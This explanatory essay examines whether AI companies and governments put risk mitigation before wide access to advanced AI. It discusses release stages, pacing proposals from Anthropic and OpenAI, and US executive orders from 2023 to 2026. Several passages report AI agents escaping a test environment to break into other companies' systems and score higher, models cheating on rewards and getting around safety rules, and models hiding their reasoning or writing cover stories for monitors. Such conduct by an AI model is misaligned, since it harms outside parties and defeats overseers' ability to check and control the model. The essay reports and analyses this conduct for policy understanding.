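# Whether risk mitigation should come before the wide spread of advanced AI

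## What it means to put risk mitigation before wide access

After training a new model, an AI company must decide who may use it, and when. The decision is hardest when the same ability makes the model both useful and dangerous. In early 2026, the American company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. That ability is useful both to people who defend computer networks and to people who break into them. According to the model's system card (a document in which a developer describes a model and its tests), Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners, for defensive work only, and did not put it on general sale.

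The company could instead have sold the model to everyone, on the theory that defenders would get more out of it than attackers, or kept it for its own staff. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026, people at Anthropic and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were debating whether to keep future models inside the company, and even whether to train new ones at all. Some saw a middle option, in which outsiders would get products for particular fields such as science and mathematics while the strongest models stayed in-house.

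All of these choices turn on a question of order: should measures against harm come before a technology spreads, or along the way?

A technology's *diffusion* is its spread into wide use. It involves both access and *adoption*, which means that people have started using the technology at work or at home. People can have access to a technology without adopting it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review on which over 30 countries and international bodies advised, counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that access depends on resources, usability and usefulness as well as on what a developer releases. For example, a model that anyone may download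 is of little use to someone without the computers to run it, while a simple chat window can put a model within reach of criminals who know little about computers.

*Risk mitigation* covers any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Developers can build it into the model, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. They can also add safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and filters that block harmful requests. Society can also take measures to build *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Bengio and colleagues cite as examples laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA and organizations that keep offline backups in case of a cyberattack.

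### What a developer can still undo

A model can pass through five stages on its way to the widest possible use, though not every model goes through all of them. These divisions are a simplification, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The most important difference between the stages, when deciding whether mitigation should come before access, is how much the developer can take back.

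**Training** produces the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A developer can stop training at any point. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI paused its training in July 2026 after some of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems. But stopping does not remove the weights already produced. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the research group METR, argued that training is in one respect harder to reverse than anything a company later does with the model on its own servers. A company can end the risks that come from using a model by ending its use, but once the weights exist, a thief can take them whether or not training continues. The company could delete them, but this would be a large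 sacrifice, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The knowledge of how to make another would also remain.

**Internal deployment** comes next. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The users are few, but the model may be writing the company's software and running its experiments. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing how the model behaved, the first time it had done this, because it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. A company can switch an internal model off. It cannot always reverse what the model did while it was on. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered a model that tampers with the results of AI safety research. If nobody noticed,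 the false results would go on guiding decisions after the model itself had gone. (Anthropic judged the overall risk of this kind of sabotage very low, though higher than for its earlier models.)

**Limited release** gives access to a chosen group of outsiders, such as firms that defend software. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, an arrangement called structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what users do and revoke their access. It can also fix a fault for everybody at once, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

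**Public release** opens the service to anyone who signs up or pays. The developer keeps the same controls, now over millions of strangers, and can still take the service down. But far more output is in circulation, and some of it can be used to build other models. In *distillation*, developers train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues describe cases in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. The student still needs substantial other training, so distillation falls well short of copying the teacher, but the student keeps the capability it has gained even if the developer withdraws the teacher.

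**Open weights** are the last stage. The developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, modify and run the model. Hosting sites can delete the files, which deters casual users, but determined users can find a saved copy elsewhere. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. The company also can no longer see how people use the model. Users can remove its safeguards and share the altered version, and a fix works only for those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues, who work for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, conclude that tests before an open release should trigger precautions at a lower level of danger than tests before a closed one. Their view carries some weight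 because Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself.

The sharpest break is between public release and open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places a red marker at that point on its chart of the ways to release a model. A company that holds a model back can still release it later, which is the simplest reason for caution. But people permanently lose the benefits they would have gotten from using the model in the meantime.

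### Three positions on the order

*Mitigation first* is the position that a developer must meet stated safety conditions before it widens access. Most people know the idea from other products. METR mentions crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices, all of which happen before the product is sold.

*Diffusion first* is the position that developers should widen access early and that society should deal with harms as they appear. People can hold this position out of concern for safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, said that safety depends on "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" just after an AI system had broken into his company. The reasoning is that outsiders who can examine and adapt a model will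 find flaws that its developer missed, and that defenders need good tools too.

*Stepwise release* lies between them. Access widens in stages, and each stage depends on the results of the previous one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a version for open weights, in which how open a model should be depends on its demonstrated safety and its particular risks. Bengio and colleagues describe the general method as release to progressively larger groups, so that faults are found while there are still few users.

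In practice the positions overlap. Someone who wants conditions met first may be happy to widen access in stages afterwards, and almost nobody on the diffusion side wants every model released openly right away. The positions probably differ most clearly in how their supporters would act when the evidence is unclear. Those who favor mitigation first would keep access closed, those who favor diffusion first would open it, and those who favor stepwise release would stay at the present stage until more is known.

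All three positions concern access. They leave open whether companies should adopt *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one version. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Like mitigation first, this proposal requires progress on safety before the next step, but it delays the development of the next, stronger model, regardless of who would use it.

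People often confuse restricting access to advanced AI with slowing its development. This was easy to do in the summer of 2026, when three documents appeared within days of each other: an open letter defending open weights, a reply from Anthropic, and a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed all three together. Anthropic had not signed the letter and warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, but it also wrote that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". In the pacing statement, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development, should that ever become necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Someone could consistently sign both this statement and the open letter if they wanted slower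 training but open weights for models that have already been trained. The Trump administration's objection, "We can't pause", which Axios quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), is also about pacing, on the ground that China would carry on. A government could hold this view and still restrict who gets to use a dangerous model.

### Four risks that arise at different stages

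How much a limit on public access achieves depends on the risk one has in mind.

*Misuse* is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose. A criminal who wants to use a model like Mythos Preview to break into a hospital's computers first has to get access to the model. Limited release makes that harder, unless the criminal can steal the weights or find another developer's model that is capable enough.

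With *misalignment*, the system itself pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example. Axios reported that OpenAI was testing its agents on a cybersecurity exercise when they left their test environment and got into other companies' systems to score higher. The harm came from OpenAI's own testing, so a ban on public access would not have prevented it. An Anthropic spokesperson made the general point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Open release may not make this risk much worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open weights because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights adds to it.

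Limiting access to an AI system may worsen the *concentration of power*. Stix and colleagues describe a company that privately uses its best system to automate its own research. Each better system speeds up the work on the next, and the company pulls ahead of its competitors while the public and the government see very little of what it is doing. They fear that this concentration of power could disrupt democratic institutions. This has not happened, and it would require AI research to speed up a great deal. Still, the possibility is a problem for anyone who wants both safety and a fair distribution of power, a tension Solaiman identified in 2023. Open weights tend to spread power, because they let many countries and small firms build on the same model.

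*Economic disruption*, such as a sudden loss of jobs or a fall in wages, comes mainly from adoption. For example, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the big AI companies. Inside those companies the change affects a few thousand people. The effect on the labor market depends on how many other employers follow, and how fast, so slower public release would probably soften it. But slower release would not necessarily prevent job losses, because a company could keep its best model to itself, sell finished software that the model wrote, and still put programmers at other companies out of work.

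### Three senses of "first"

When a company says that safety comes first, it may mean that it won't release a system until the tests are done. It may mean that safety matters more than revenue whenever the two conflict. Or it may mean that safety work gets money, staff and computing power before other work does.

An airline that ranks safety above punctuality still pursues both on an ordinary day, with the same crews and aircraft. The ranking only shows when there is ice on the wings and the flight has to wait. Similarly, an AI company can rank safety above growth while it sells its products and studies their risks. An outsider who sees it doing both learns very little about which it ranks higher until the two goals conflict.

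Funding is easier to observe, at least in principle. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power. Yet a company might spend most of its computing power on making models stronger and still refuse to release one until it has passed every test. Safety would then come before release but receive much less funding than model development. A company could also fund safety generously and still release a model on a fixed date, whatever the tests showed.

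### What each kind of evidence can settle

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench ineffective rules, and if they wait for conclusive data, serious harm may happen first. In the meantime, they have several kinds of evidence, which are useful for answering different questions.

Public statements show what a company or government has promised, but they are much weaker evidence of what it will do once keeping the promise conflicts with its other interests. Laws are firmer because they specify who has a duty and when it begins, though their effect can depend heavily on a single word. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that, in most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

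Arguments for and against waiting cannot establish how large a risk is, but a good one reveals the assumption on which two people disagree. Formal models express that assumption mathematically. They can show how long it is worth waiting, but only if someone supplies a probability of disaster and a value for earlier benefits.

Earlier technologies are useful evidence because their outcomes are known, but it is always uncertain whether they are similar enough to advanced AI. METR thinks that cars and toys are a poor comparison for powerful AI, because their risks fall mainly on the buyer, and that research on dangerous pathogens is a better one. Controlled trials avoid this problem by testing AI directly. Researchers give a model to some people and withhold it from others, so they can tell whether access made the difference, though only for the model and task they tested. The restricted releases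 of 2026 involved real models and real attackers, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the same models had gone on general sale on the same day.

Researchers have also measured *imitation lag*, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others offering it. *Beyond the Binary* puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at only a few months. One can use such a figure to estimate how long a single company's restraint keeps a capability out of general use. Finding out what defenders accomplish in that time requires separate evidence.

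## What AI companies say should come first

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a two-step plan for superintelligence (AI that is much smarter than people) in *The Gentle Singularity*. Developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. Then they should make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it.

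Altman set a high bar for the first step, because an AI system could please its users every day and still not meet it. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, whose algorithms predict people's short-term preferences very well and exploit them to keep people scrolling, against their long-term interest.

This plan puts mitigation first, but only loosely. Altman hedged it ("might be something like") and offered no test for whether anyone had solved alignment. The order also covered only superintelligence, not ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people already relied on every day. Altman himself pointed out that a small misalignment, multiplied across all of them, could do a great deal of damage. He put alignment before the *spread* of superintelligence but didn't say that it should also come before anyone builds it, so OpenAI could follow both steps and still train stronger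 models as fast as it liked.

### OpenAI's three goals

A year later the order had changed. In *Built for broad benefit*, a plan that OpenAI published on June 8, Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave the company three main goals: build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work). They treat safety as a requirement on these goals rather than as a fourth goal. They write that the automated researcher should remain steerable and accountable, and that powerful systems should stay aligned with human intent and under human control.

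Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and they think OpenAI will need this help to make enough progress on alignment. Their 2026 plan therefore makes powerful AI a requirement for solving alignment, which in the 2025 essay had to come before the spread of such AI.

There is a reasonable argument for this order. Alignment is a hard research problem, and if AI can do research, it makes sense to use it on alignment. But the same automated researcher would also speed up work on capabilities, and people would have to be able to trust its results. Anthropic has already had to consider whether a model might tamper with safety research. So the plan depends on a period in which AI systems are good enough to help with alignment but still weak enough for people to check their work. Altman and Pachocki give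 no argument that there will be such a period, or that it will last long enough.

Altman and Pachocki also count wide access as a safeguard. They believe that a future with widely shared power is safer because more of the world can help build resilience. They compare AI to cars, which societies made broadly beneficial by adding seatbelts, traffic laws, driver's licenses and crash tests rather than by stopping people from driving. If they are right, holding a model back carries a safety risk too, since fewer people can help work out which safeguards are needed. Their argument also makes OpenAI's priorities hard to identify, because the company could say it was putting safety first whether it released a model or withheld it.

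The plan allows for slowing the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) "when needed", but the slowdown would be coordinated by an international organization that does not exist yet. Altman and Pachocki do not name any condition under which OpenAI would slow down alone.

### Anthropic's tests before release

In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something stricter in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei compared this to the way the United States regulates airplanes.

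Amodei would add conditions for AI models but remove some for products that people make with AI, such as medicines. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and he worries more that regulators will delay such products than that they will miss a danger. He suggests, for example, that regulators prepare now to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, once those predictions work.

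The demand for binding tests was new. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought the right policy was transparency, meaning that developers should disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and Amodei feared that early laws would regulate the wrong things. He says this had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort (a figure that looks illustrative, not measured) while some of the biggest risks are not covered at all. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability convinced him that the risks had arrived.

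### The employees' statement

By late July the discussion had moved from releasing models to developing them. In "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the government to help slow AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to support it when the time comes.

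The signers went to the government because they believed no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure" (quoted in Axios). Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Some signers went much further than the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

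Amodei and Pachocki signed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so it was mostly not a staff revolt against their employers. It is better evidence of what the leadership was willing to say in public than of what employees would have written by themselves.

Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, also signed the statement. Their signatures don't bind either company. The statement concerns only pacing, so it doesn't show what Google DeepMind or Meta would require before a release.

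Staff at the Chinese developer Z.AI worked with Concordia AI to write a framework for open-weight models that puts mitigation before access. But the framework leaves out loss of control, the danger that worries the American signers most, so a developer could follow it completely and see no reason for pacing.

### Why Amodei wanted to slow down in 2026 but not in 2023

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must now slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He had long been skeptical of slowing down, and in an earlier essay he called even a substantial slowdown untenable because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple and authoritarian countries would keep going.

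Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

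These are reasons to be more afraid, but they don't show that a delay would help. That depends on what researchers could do with the extra time, a question Amodei thinks the people calling for a pause in 2023 could not answer. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anybody to a significant degree, so there was little to study. He compares it to researching human psychology by running experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can investigate, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

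The argument is good but incomplete. On this view, the value of a delay depends on how much researchers can learn during it, which has clearly increased. But a delay in 2023 could still have had value, because governments could have used the time to write laws and set up testing bodies, both of which Amodei now says are running late. He also doesn't estimate how much safer an extra year would make people, so it is hard to tell from his essay how long a delay would be justified.

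Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance.

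Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes it possible to check whether a company that has promised to slow down is doing so. This step doesn't slow anything down itself, but without it the second step would depend on rivals trusting each other.

OpenAI was moving in a similar direction, though more in response to events. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. By September, Altman was talking to staff about a voluntary joint pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

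### The staff doubts and the proposals of November 2026

On November 24, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. One technical reason for the doubts is that developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety rules. Another is that developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this behavior, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them.

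Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. The two dozen anonymous sources may not be representative, since worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, neither company denied that the problem exists in the replies Mills quotes.

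Six days later, both companies published proposals within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. He asked instead for a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

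He also announced what Anthropic was doing without a law. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of the model's alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The waiting period restricts only this kind of internal deployment and doesn't set when the public gets access. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research during those 14 days.

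OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, gives human control as the reason both for this limit and for continuing to build AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limit can increase with confidence in safety measures "and as human capabilities grow". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the rule as requiring safeguards before each step up in capability.

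This is a bigger departure from the 2025 essay than it may seem. In that essay, the next step after solving alignment was to spread superintelligence as widely as possible. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), Altman and Brockman now warn that even a fully aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. So solving alignment would no longer be enough to make wide release the next step.

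A limit also needs a measure. Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which scores how badly a model predicts text, so that a lower score is better. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and the logarithm of the perplexity is the model's average surprise per token:

log-perplexity = total surprise ÷ number of tokens

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models cut text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity, or average surprise per token, is 1.0. If the other divides it into 143 tokens, it scores 0.7 and appears to have reached Pachocki's range, although it is no more capable.

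Developers could probably fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and Pachocki also proposed using other measurements. According to 凤凰网, he concedes that perplexity misses much of what models gain from reasoning step by step. That seems to me the more serious problem for a safety limit, because a model could become much more dangerous without its score changing.

### What the stated order changes

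The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Stated order | Condition for going further | Costly commitment | What comes first in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Solve alignment, then spread superintelligence | Alignment solved, with no test given | None | Research on superintelligence |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Three goals together, with safety as a requirement on them | Systems stay safe and under human control | None | An automated AI researcher |
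| Amodei, June 2026 | Test models before release, approve AI-made medicines faster | Acceptable risk in four areas, as judged by outsiders | Money to promote the proposals | Outside testing |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Build the tools for slowing, then decide whether to slow | None for release | None | Ways to verify a slowdown |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slow capabilities so that safety can keep up | Evaluators confirm that companies took enough time | Access for outside evaluators | Outside checks on training and safety promises |
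| Amodei, November 2026 | The same, with a law behind it | Risk assessments, tests and audits | Six-week training delay, 14-day wait | Security, monitoring and alignment |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Keep building, under a limit that can rise | Safeguards that match each level of capability | None new, though OpenAI cites an earlier pause | Shared standards and a measure of capability |

What a company says should come first seems to affect where some of its effort goes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that during the delay Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. OpenAI's goal of a personal AGI for everybody suggests a focus on making models cheap and easy to use.

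But both companies are building AI that does AI research, even though their leaders have described their priorities very differently. OpenAI lists it as a goal. Anthropic wants a speed limit on it, yet Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's internal code by June, according to Axios. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

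### How much to believe

A company's statement is better evidence of its priorities if making it insincerely would have hurt the company. A company risks little by calling for a law that binds everyone, because its competitors would have to slow down too, and it risks nothing by asking for an international body that doesn't exist.

The six-week delay is more convincing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic gave up half of it. Amodei also says that no security incident prompted the delay. OpenAI says that it also hurt its competitive position when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. But 凤凰网 reports that this pause followed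 a series of incidents, including one in which an agent got around its internet restrictions and caused a leak of users' images, so OpenAI may only have been doing what it had to.

The 14-day wait is much weaker evidence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times points out, so the company adopted less than a quarter of what he thinks is right. The newspaper attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and the race with other companies. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations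 of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks.

The companies' financial interests also matter when reading these documents. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay, and its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83. On the morning he announced the delay, they were up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a great sacrifice. A reputation for caution can help a company sell to banks and hospitals. Quartz read one of Amodei's earlier essays on the dangers of AI as partly "a positioning statement", and the same could be said of Altman's essays on access, since OpenAI makes money when more people use its products.

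Amodei answers that commercial motives can promote safety. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a safety practice is affordable, attracts talented people because of it, and so pushes its rivals to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay in front, which makes the others race as well. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. That is probably fair, and it means that one such act is weak evidence that the company will do the same next time.

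Outsiders can also mistake an ordinary business decision for caution. The week Altman discussed a pause with his staff, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This limited public access, but Siddiqui reports that the reason was a shortage of computing capacity.

Anthropic's delayed training run, due to start in January 2027, will be a better test. Amodei has promised to postpone it again if he is not satisfied with the progress on safety and security. Anthropic will decide what counts as satisfactory, but it now has outside evaluators on site who may be able to tell whether the promise was sincere.

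## What governments put first, in their statements and in law

By late 2026, executives and employees of the leading AI companies were asking governments for rules that would bind all of those companies. The American government had spent 2025 removing rules and began reviewing the strongest models before release only in 2026. The European Union kept its rules for those models but postponed its rules for AI in hiring and credit.

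### From the Biden order to June 2026

President Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but did not let the government block a release. The order also covered much more than catastrophes. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists privacy, discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs among the order's concerns.

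Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In July the White House published an action plan. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* presents it as part of a race for "global dominance". The plan's first pillar is faster innovation, followed by infrastructure and diplomacy.

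Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) reports that a December 2025 order from Trump had the Commerce Department list burdensome state AI laws, and that the administration considered using federal funds to press states to drop them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) recounts that the White House recommended a single national standard in March 2026.

Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general sale. On June 2 Trump signed an order on advanced AI, which the law firm WilmerHale calls a notable turn towards concern for safety and security in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, points out that in 2023 the Biden White House had also obtained voluntary promises of testing before release, so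 the turn was smaller than it looked.

### How the June order works

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision rests on classified tests of how well the model can attack or defend computer systems.
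2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order puts the 30 days before the *limited* release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The public therefore waits longer than 30 days if the partners get any head start. But the order doesn't set a length for the partners' stage or a result that a model must achieve to leave it. The developer still decides when the public gets the model, which makes this a weak kind of stepwise release.

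The order also widens access for some users by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The aim is to give defenders a head start, which requires holding the model back from the public while getting it to defenders quickly.

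The strictest sentence in the order limits the government, providing that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This rules out the "FDA for AI" to which some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The FDA is the agency that approves American medicines. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, an adviser and the former White House AI czar, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for the sentence. Sacks also won the 30-day limit. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Politico, and Trump had canceled the signing of a stricter version because he thought it could hurt American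 competitiveness.

The bar limits only how officials may read one section of one order, so Congress could still pass a licensing law and agencies could still use powers they already had. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, was reporting that the administration dictated which companies could use new models. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security.

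### A secret framework with a gap for open weights

Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline but did not publish it. The June order classifies the tests, and there is a fair argument for that, since a public list of dangerous hacking skills could help attackers and let developers train their models to look harmless. But the order does not classify the whole framework. A White House official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that unclassified material is not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone.

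Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models the framework included or who the trusted partners were. Smaller AI companies objected because a firm that doesn't know the threshold can't plan for it, and may have to compete with a trusted partner that got the best model weeks earlier. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still described the framework as unpublished and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

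Gao reports that the framework covers only closed models. Two people with knowledge of an August meeting said Trump's advisers told companies that the government would not, for now, start this round of voluntary tests on open-weight models. If mitigation should come first, this exemption is backwards, because open-weight releases are the only kind that nobody can recall. The exemption makes more sense as a way to protect access or help American open models compete with Chinese ones. It also does less harm while open-weight models trail closed ones, because reviewers will already have seen similar abilities in a closed model.

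### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On September 14, 2026, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Two weeks later he signed a safety accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the accord's official name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the audit reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies already did or had already promised some of this. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

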